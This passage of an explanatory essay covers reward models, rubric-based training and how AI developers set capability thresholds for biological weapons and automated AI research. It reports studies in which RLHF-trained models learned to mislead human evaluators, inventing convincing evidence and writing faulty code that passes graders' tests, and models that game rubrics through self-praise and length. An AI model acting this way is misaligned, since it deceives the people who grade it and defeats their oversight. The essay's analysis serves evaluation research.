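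The missing zero point does little harm during training, because adding *c(x)* raises the reward of every answer to *x* equally and doesn't change their ranking. It matters when a developer wants to use the reward as a grade, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to show to a user. Comparisons can help with that decision only if one of the answers compared represents the standard. Labelers could compare each answer with a barely acceptable one, much as Pollitt wanted to mix old examination scripts with new ones.

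### Beating the people who wrote the posts

A feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote summaries that labelers preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43% of its comparisons. Correcting for length lowered the win rate of a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters by about 5 points, to about 65%. Labelers could say they had no preference, but these percentages don't show ties separately.

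Absolute scores confirmed that the larger feedback-trained model did better than the human baseline, but they also showed that the baseline was not very strong. The human summaries came from Reddit users describing their own posts, not from editors. When labelers scored summaries one at a time from 1 to 7, only 23% of the human summaries got a 7, compared with 45% of the model's.

Labelers rated the human reference summaries of news articles lower than the articles' first three sentences, with averages of 5.54 and 6.23 out of 7. Length explained some of the gap, but the copied sentences still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after a correction for it. Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had most strongly preferred the copied sentences. The human summary left out a key point in 13 of them and added information that wasn't in the article in 10. The references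 were highlights from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Evaluators who reported only a win rate against these references could have concluded that copying three sentences was better than human summarizing.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for the reward. As they weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. Eventually its scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

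### When approval rises and correctness does not

Labelers could see that the over-trained summaries were bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks on which errors are harder to spot. The model either answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer, or wrote a program. The questions had an answer key and the programs had tests, so the researchers could compare people's approval with actual correctness.

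Researchers trained small models in three ways. For the questions, one reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, a rule that imitated how people in a pilot study had checked code. Evaluators then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions per dataset. They saw one output at a time and did not know which version had produced it. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. The 10 students who judged programs had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

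| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the second, the evaluators became less accurate than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often.

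This problem affects any test that relies on the same kind of judgment. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right both before and after training. Before training, graders approve 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Afterwards, they approve the same 40 right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Approval rises from 60% to 70% only because graders approve more wrong answers. A win rate can rise in the same way, and a human baseline doesn't prevent it, because the people who produced the baseline had no comparable training in pleasing graders. Longer grading should help. GDPval's professionals spent over an hour on a comparison, while the evaluators in this study had minutes.

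The evidence for the two question-answering results is weaker than it first appeared. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports that the training code cut stories to about a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they couldn't check the answers against it. Training under these conditions could teach a model little except how to produce answers that sound right.

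Chandna and colleagues reran the training with Chatbot Arena votes. They used a newer model that reasoned step by step, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two cases, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

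The forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team, which argues that many developers truncate long texts to save computing power, and that a judge without the story resembles a person with no time to read it. The second argument is not very convincing, since the study's own evaluators did have the story. The programming result is more reliable. The study's code also truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that effect.

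Training on a judge's approval most likely rewards truth when the judge can check it and persuasion when the judge can't. How strongly well-run training rewards persuasion is still unknown, but the effect should be largest on work that is hard to check, where evaluators also depend most on expert opinion.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric can make checking easier by stating what a good answer contains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions, with an average of about 7.5 criteria per question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, and an essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 units over the first four hours. In the simplest version, the reward was the share of available points the answer earned,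 as on HealthBench. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, criteria about avoiding common mistakes 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Another version, which worked better overall, showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with several kinds of 1-to-10 score and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations to see what the rubric contributed.

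| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two-thirds of the improvement from the first row to the best row. Much of a rubric's value may therefore come from the expert knowledge it contains rather than its checklist format. None of these models were trained on comparisons, so the results don't show that rubrics work better than RLHF.

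HealthBench also resembled the training, because both used rubrics and had GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A model that had learned to satisfy that judge would have an advantage. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is a more independent check. The model trained with rubrics did 7% better on it in relative terms than the one trained on plain scores, a much smaller gain than the 31% on HealthBench.

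A rubric written before training can't cover every way a model will find to exploit it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that learn to praise their own advice as "the most relevant", which can lead a judge to rate it that way. The paper's method uses comparisons to find new criteria during training. For each request, a language model compares eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight new criteria. The judge then scores answers against the extended rubric.

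The model trained with only human-written rubrics had a win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval. The win rate was 48.1% when criteria drawn from single answers were added to the rubrics, and 55.0% when the added criteria came from comparing answers. This fits the earlier finding that judges notice more when they see two outputs together.

However, most of these gains disappear after AlpacaEval corrects for length. The model's corrected win rate was 28.2% before training, 28.0% after training on human-written rubrics, and 30.4% after training on the criteria from comparisons. Training on rubrics seems to have taught the model to write longer answers. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 38.1%, or about seven more correct answers out of 198.

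Rubrics also don't replace answer keys where they exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining exact checking for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Unlike a reward model's score, a rubric score has a meaningful top and bottom, but a common training method discards that information. Both Gunjal and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several answers to a request and learns from

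*advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation*

Two answers with rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two answers with rewards of 0.8 and 0.9. The model learns only which answer in each group was better. The developer can still see from the raw scores that both answers in the first group were poor.

### The cost of judging a group

Scoring a group of *k* answers takes *k* judgments, while comparing every pair takes *k(k − 1)/2*. For the groups of 16 that Gunjal and colleagues used, that is 16 scores or 120 comparisons, rising to 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But a judge that checks an average of 7.5 criteria per answer, one at a time, also makes 16 × 7.5 = 120 judgments. Rubrics therefore save computing only if the judge handles several criteria at once or each check takes little computing. Developers can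 also reduce the number of comparisons to 16 by matching every answer against one opponent.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made it cheaper to check an answer against a criterion. Their judge, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, processes the answer and the criterion. A simple classifier then uses the model's internal state to estimate the chance that the answer meets the criterion, so the model doesn't need to write out a verdict. They trained the classifier on 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43.

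Xie and colleagues then trained the same language model twice, once with this judge and once with an ordinary judge of 8 billion parameters. The large judge used 24.98 hours of computing, 10.7 times the small judge's 2.33 hours. The whole training run was only about a fifth shorter with the small judge, because judging was one part of the work and ran in parallel. The trained model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the small judge and to 0.594 with the large one.

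GPT-4o also graded the final answers, which probably favored the judge that had learned from GPT-4o's verdicts. In a blind check of 100 cases, members of the research team preferred the answers of the model trained with the small judge to the untrained model's answers 72 times. This supports the finding that training improved the answers, but it doesn't test whether the small judge was better than the large one.

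A judge that is more accurate in a test can still train a worse model. Larger versions of the same classifier agreed with GPT-4o more often but trained worse models. The model trained with the 8-billion-parameter version reached a final score of only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that this version gave too many answers nearly the same extreme score, which left little difference within a group to learn from.

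### Training without a single quality score

A reward model gives each answer one score, so like an Elo rating it can't represent a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the assumption of one quality score. It trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts the probability that people prefer the first. It then looks for the language model π with the best guaranteed win rate:

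*maximize, over π, the lowest value of P(π beats π′) against any rival π′*

No model can guarantee a win rate above 50% against every opponent, because any model ties on average with a copy of itself. A model that guarantees 50% is a Nash equilibrium, the game theory term for a strategy from which no player gains by switching.

In the earlier example of three lawyers, majorities prefer memo A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the training data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, a reward model gives all three memos the same score. If they contain many more comparisons of A with B, A gets the highest score, and training pushes the language model toward A even though two of the three lawyers prefer C to A. The Nash solution is to write each memo a third of the time. Against a rival that always writes A, it wins a third of the time when it writes B, two-thirds when it writes C, and half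 when it writes A, or 50% overall.

This is a fair compromise if people really have different priorities. It makes less sense if the cycles come from grading errors, because varying the answer at random then helps no one. Full cycles were rare in most of the tests of model judges described earlier, so the practical gain may be small. Nash learning also lacks a zero point, so a model that no rival beats could still write unusable memos.

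Related methods train directly on wins and losses. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao and colleagues gave each answer a reward of 1 if it beat an opponent's answer and 0 if it lost, without fitting a reward model. To stop the model from winning by length, they also gave no reward to an answer more than 300 words longer than its opponent's. After 500 training steps, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 51.2%, compared with 49.0% for a model trained on a conventional reward model's scores. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the gap between them. The two runs also used different judges.

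Zhao and colleagues also tried their own version of Direct Nash Optimization, which is based on the same idea as Nash learning. It scored 32.5%, slightly below the untrained model's 33.4%. They compared its answers with those of only one fixed opponent, so this is weak evidence against Nash methods in general.

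## How the two methods bear on thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Several AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are hard to test because evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a weapon and see whether a model helps. They use written questions, paper plans and harmless laboratory work instead, and these can give very different impressions of how dangerous a model is.

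### What a model must do to cross a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4, which took effect in July. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

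Footnotes make CB-2 more precise. The team might have millions of dollars and several people with recent PhDs from leading universities, and the experts it lacks might number in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do in a world with only the best AI of 2023.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar pair of levels. A model has "High" capability if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat. It has "Critical" capability if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale.

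None of these definitions includes a win rate or a test score, and Anthropic's two each combine a comparison with an absolute requirement. CB-1 compares people with and without the model, and requires that they end up with a usable weapon. CB-2 compares the model with a leading specialist, but the model doesn't have to be better than the specialist, only good enough for the team to succeed without one. A model could beat most biologists in side-by-side comparisons and still fail at the step where the team needed help.

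Anthropic changed the comparison in CB-2 in May 2026. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In April, Anthropic had conceded in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's tests and safeguards) that on a very literal reading many models already gave such help, because they make scientists more productive in general. Anthropic (2026) says the revision tracks the threat better. The new wording covers less damaging weapons, but it requires more help from the model, which must now replace a specialist.

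### OpenAI's o1 against the experts

OpenAI (2024) reported both win rates and absolute scores in the December system card for its reasoning model o1. For the win rates, 46 biology experts compared pairs of long answers to questions about creating biological threats, one from a model and one from a human expert. They judged which answer was more accurate, easier to understand and easier to carry out in a laboratory. The version of o1 without safety mitigations won 75% of comparisons on accuracy, 69% on ease of understanding and 80% on ease of execution. OpenAI doesn't say how it counted ties.

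OpenAI drew each human answer at random from the three best-scoring answers by experts with internet access, which made the baseline stricter than a typical expert's answer. It also reformatted the human answers to reduce differences in style.

The results of OpenAI's absolute tests were less alarming. In one test, o1 had to explain how to fix 108 laboratory protocols, each containing a serious error. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience took the same test. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 57%, and every model scored below both. On BioLP-Bench, a similar test, o1 scored 33% to 34% and the average expert scored 38.4%. o1 scored above the experts' median of 57% but not above their consensus of 80% on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up only by doing the work or knowing someone who has.

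OpenAI did not base its decision on any one of these results. The table shows what would have happened if it had used a simple rule.

| Invented rule: o1 is at expert level if it... | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| wins most comparisons with expert answers | 69% to 80% | yes |
| beats the median expert on tacit knowledge | above 57% | yes |
| beats the expert consensus on tacit knowledge | not above 80% | no |
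| beats the median expert on protocol errors | below 42% | no |
| beats the average expert on BioLP-Bench | 33% to 34%, against 38.4% | no |

The grading method can't account for all of this disagreement, because the tests also differed in content. A long answer can win a comparison by covering more ground and explaining it more clearly, even if it misses a detail the procedure depends on, whereas an answer in the protocol test fails if it misses the planted error, however well it reads. The experts who judged ease of execution also didn't carry out the procedures, so their verdicts reflect how easy the procedures sounded.

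OpenAI could have separated the effect of the method from the effect of the content by comparing o1's rubric scores with those of the human answers. A model judge graded o1's long answers against detailed rubrics, and o1 did well on four of the five stages of creating a threat but poorly on coming up with the idea. OpenAI must also have scored the human answers, since it picked the best-scoring ones for the comparisons. If the human answers had scored as high as o1's on the same rubrics, the 75% win rate would look more like a preference for o1's way of writing. If they had scored much lower, the protocol test would look like the exception.

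OpenAI rated o1's risk in this area as Medium. It concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that non-experts would still lack the hands-on skills. This reasoning depends on who would use the model, which none of the five rules accounts for. It also explains why a high win rate against experts wasn't decisive, since an expert's written answer may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

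### Where to put the pass mark

A developer must also set a threshold before a win rate can trigger any action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test with 33 questions about biological weapons. Outside experts graded the answers with a rubric for each question, and Anthropic counted how often the model did better than people with relevant PhDs. Opus 4 did better on 17 questions, or 52%. Anthropic had set its threshold at matching or beating the PhD holders on more than 80% of questions, so it judged the model to be well below the level of concern, though the same result would have exceeded a threshold of 50%.

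The higher pass mark is defensible because Anthropic was using the model's answers as a proxy for those of a novice with the model's help, and a novice will probably misunderstand or misuse some of what the model writes. But the 80% figure is still a judgment call. o1 clearly beat the experts, yet under that pass mark it would have failed on accuracy and understanding and been borderline on ease of execution.

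Human reference lines on absolute tests have the opposite problem, because models passed some of them long ago. Experts averaged 22.1% on a virology test with images, although Anthropic notes that they were answering questions in their own specialties. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which came out before Opus 4, had already passed that score, and Anthropic released it without the stronger safeguards. If passing the expert average were enough to cross a threshold, that release would have broken the policy. Anthropic now treats the test as one of several signs of notable ability.

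A fixed pass mark can also produce inconsistent results when scores are close to it. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Above 0.80 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.81 | 0.94 | yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 0.77 | 0.91 | no |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 0.81 | 0.87 | yes |

A company that relied only on the pass mark would have concluded that Mythos 5 was safer than its predecessor. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic attributes the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the rubric rewards, and doesn't think the model was less capable. That is plausible, since rubrics often favor longer answers. But a developer could use the same explanation to dismiss any inconvenient score, so it is more convincing when other tests support it, as they did here.

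### Trials with and without the model

The CB-1 threshold is about what people can do with a model's help, which a test of the model alone can't show. In an uplift trial, evaluators give a model to some participants and not to others, then compare the two groups' work.

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

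| | Internet only | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 25% ± 13 | 42% ± 11 | 63% ± 13 |
| Ratio to the control group | 1 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Participants with critical failures | all | all | all |

The three rows suggest different levels of danger. People did two and a half times as well at the task with Opus 4, judging by the ratio, but the absolute score shows that their plans still lacked over a third of what the rubric required. The critical failures suggest that none of the plans would have worked.

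Anthropic based its limits on the ratio, treating up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. But the ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. The same Opus 4 plans would have produced a ratio of 3.15 against a control group that scored 20%, and 2.1 against one that scored 30%. The upper limit was also impossible to reach in this trial, because the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, since the largest possible gain was 75.

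The groups were also too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. If the ±13 is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. The interval is wider if the ±13 is a margin of error. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put more weight on critical failures. It gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure that other scientists had already published. Graders used a 96-point rubric that included 18 possible critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided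 in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable, and the best protocol had two critical failures.

The number of critical failures can fall a long way before anyone writes a protocol that would work. Suppose the 18 failures are equally likely and independent.

| Average critical failures | Protocols with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

Reducing the number of failures from 6.6 to 4.3 barely changes the chance of success, while reducing it from 1.8 to 0.9 more than doubles that chance. The failure count is therefore a better early warning than the success rate, which would stay near zero and then rise quickly. The real failures are probably correlated, so the percentages are only illustrative.

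Such counts are also noisy. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, which may explain part of the difference, but with only ten people in each group, it could also be due to chance.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor also doesn't measure the difference from 2023, which is what Anthropic's policy concerns. The internet-only control group is the more relevant comparison. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group, but the latter had only six people.

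An uplift trial can also underestimate a model if the participants make its results worse. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview by itself five times on the same task, with additional tools, and it averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 for the biologists who used it. Five runs are too few to show that the biologists made the results worse, but there is no sign that they helped.

### From written plans to laboratory work

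A written plan can score well and still fail when someone who has never grown cells tries to follow it. Anthropic acknowledges that the virology procedure would be difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial that measured the work of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

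This result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the Opus 4 trial, in which a model from the same period more than doubled people's scores. The most likely explanation is that the models improved the written part of the work much more than the practical part. This supports OpenAI's view in the o1 decision that hands-on skills were the main obstacle for non-experts.

But a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. If the trial split the 153 people evenly and about half of the control group completed a task, the groups would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for the result to be significant. If only one in ten completed it, they would have to differ by about 10 points, which would double the success rate. The models are also more than a year old. The trial is good evidence that rubric scores for plans overstated the practical help available in 2025, but much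 weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Whether a model can replace a specialist

For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who try to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it offers insights that only a few world-leading experts could provide. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would treat a median rating of 2 as a sign of CB-1 ability. It would treat ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from at least three experts in total, as a sign that CB-2 ability was plausible.

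Each expert rates one model against a fixed scale, so this is absolute grading, but the scale consists of comparisons with people the expert has to imagine. This fits Laming's claim that all judgement is comparison. The imagined comparison also makes a rating of 4 hard to interpret, because an ordinary expert may not recognize advice that only a handful of people could give, or may mistake a confident error for such advice.

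The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic reports that the median rating for Mythos 5.1 among the biologists was also 2. Two chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, and another gave it a 0. The biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated Mythos 5.1 no higher, although the automated tests showed modest gains.

When ratings vary this much, the result depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 40% of all qualified experts would give a model a 4, which is more than the rule requires. A panel of nine would still include fewer than three such experts about 23% of the time, and would then fall short of the rule's requirement.

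Anthropic has also tested more directly whether specialists still have an advantage. For Mythos 5, it paired each of six PhD biologists with an expert in using language models and gave each team 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Independent experts graded the strategies, and two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

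Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single evaluation. The test is relevant because a team that does as well without a specialist has presumably replaced one. But every team had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. There were also only six teams, so if the two groups were equally good, generalists would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance.

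The order changed when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The two specialist teams did slightly better overall, although the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure and the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had a specialist. Together, the two exercises suggest that the model removes most of the specialists' advantage on a written task of this kind, but they don't show whether the designs would work.

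### How Anthropic reached its verdicts

Anthropic has treated its recent leading models as if they had crossed CB-1, while saying it is hard to be confident that they have. It has decided that none has crossed CB-2, but for Mythos 5 it called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models."

The evidence for crossing CB-2 included the crop exercise, strong results on a prediction task with unpublished biological data, and reports from experts that Mythos 5 did work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist. The evidence against it came mainly from the experts' criticisms that Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas they considered new, tended to choose complicated designs over simple ones, and sometimes carried out plans after noticing flaws in them.

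The wording of the threshold probably affected the verdict. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could likely speed up expert teams' work on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success." Under the definition that applied until late May, the help given to such teams only had to be significant, which is difficult to distinguish from what Anthropic described. That definition also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19, so it isn't certain that Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had announced in April that it would probably change the wording, so it is unlikely to have done so only to clear Mythos 5.

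Anthropic gives several reasons for weighing all the evidence together instead of relying on one test. Its automated tests cover short, well-defined tasks, and models usually do worse on real work. Getting the best out of a model takes scientific skill and experience with language models, which an attacker may lack. Anthropic also can't build the designs to see whether they work. It therefore regards automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for a decision about its most capable models.

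Simple rules for combining tests also have a statistical drawback. Suppose a company runs five independent tests, and each one wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time and correctly flags a dangerous one 80% of the time. If one flag is enough to cross the threshold, 41% of safe models will cross it. If all five tests must flag the model, only 33% of dangerous models will cross it. A rule in between, such as three flags out of five, would do much better than either, and the company could announce it in advance.

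### What the critics object to

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but complained that nobody knows what score would have changed that conclusion. In the model's tests, no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without AI would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Like McCaslin and colleagues, Mowshowitz worries about a long series of small steps, and doubts that these methods will identify the first dangerous model in advance.

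The complaint is mostly fair. Anthropic published benchmarks for some tests, such as the share of experts who must give a 4, but no rule for combining the results. Its policy says the company can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Without such a rule, outsiders can check the individual results but not the overall conclusion Anthropic draws from them.

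In a review on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR objects that the Mythos 5.1 decision depends mostly on human-run exercises in which the model failed to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated advice. This is a serious weakness when the rating panels are small and their members disagree as much as the chemists did. Replacing the panels with automated tests wouldn't solve the problem, because models have already passed most of those tests and the rest provide little evidence about judgement. Larger panels, with some members who don't know which model they are rating, would be a better remedy.

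The news site gentic.news describes a bias toward the verdict "not crossed," which arises because the evidence is rarely strong enough to prove that a model has crossed a threshold. The site favors intermediate warning levels, which would require less proof. Anthropic already does this in part. It gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards without concluding that the model needed them. It also restricted advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

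The verdict on CB-2 therefore changed less than the dispute suggests. When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, which it largely did for Fable 5, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The threshold makes a greater difference to security. For models over CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, even from well-resourced thieves, though it doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally. It judged that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards.

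## How the two methods bear on thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic recommends similar protection against theft for models that could automate AI research. Such models might speed up the development of their successors so much that the dangers behind Anthropic's other thresholds, including those for weapons, would arrive very quickly. Research ability is easier to test than weapons ability because evaluators can give a model real research to do. But the thresholds for AI research concern a company's whole staff and its rate of progress, and no set of tasks measures either directly.

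### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that did 95% of the research better than anyone at Anthropic would not meet this condition, because the company would still need some of those people for the rest. The cost limit probably matters less, since in TasteVal, which tests skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, a run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

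The second condition is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models, both without significant AI help. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automated research rather than extra staff or computing power. Anthropic counts expected doublings as well as observed ones.

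A footnote in the policy explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power, and better algorithms make each unit of it 3 times as effective. Together these amount to a 9-fold increase in effective computing power. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

*9 × 9 = 81*

An 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, because progress compounds. If computing power still grows 3-fold in the faster year, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold increase, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

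Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labor this would take. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if labor and computing power matter equally, then

*rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)*

Tripling the rate with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is about four to nine times at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about twelve. By the same formula, an AI assistant that only doubled every researcher's output would speed up overall progress by about 21%.

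The policy itself caused confusion about the distinction between productivity and progress. The February 2026 version described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which could be read as doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in aggregate capabilities. On Cotra's assumptions, this is a much more demanding standard than doubling productivity.

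A company could double its pace of research well before it could replace its staff. If AI did eight-ninths of the research work almost instantly, and people spent all their time on the rest, they would get nine times as much done. Anthropic would then have met the second condition while still needing people for a ninth of the work.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework considers how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with how they worked in 2024. A model has "High" capability if it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level, like Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, has one condition about replacing people and another about speed.

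| Policy | Replacing people | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | all its research scientists and engineers, at up to 5 times the cost | double the rate without significant AI help |
| OpenAI, April 2025 ("Critical") | a superhuman AI research scientist | a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost | substantially faster than historical rates |

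Anthropic's threshold refers to a doubling of the normal rate of progress, and OpenAI's Critical level refers to five times the normal rate. In the units of Anthropic's footnote, the first would mean an 81-fold increase in a year and the second a 59,000-fold increase. The same evidence could therefore put a company over Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind gives no number, which leaves it the most room for judgment.

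OpenAI's High level uses a human baseline fixed at 2024. It compares the model with an extra engineer assigned to each OpenAI researcher, but the comparison is hypothetical because OpenAI never tested that arrangement in 2024.

### What tests of single tasks can settle

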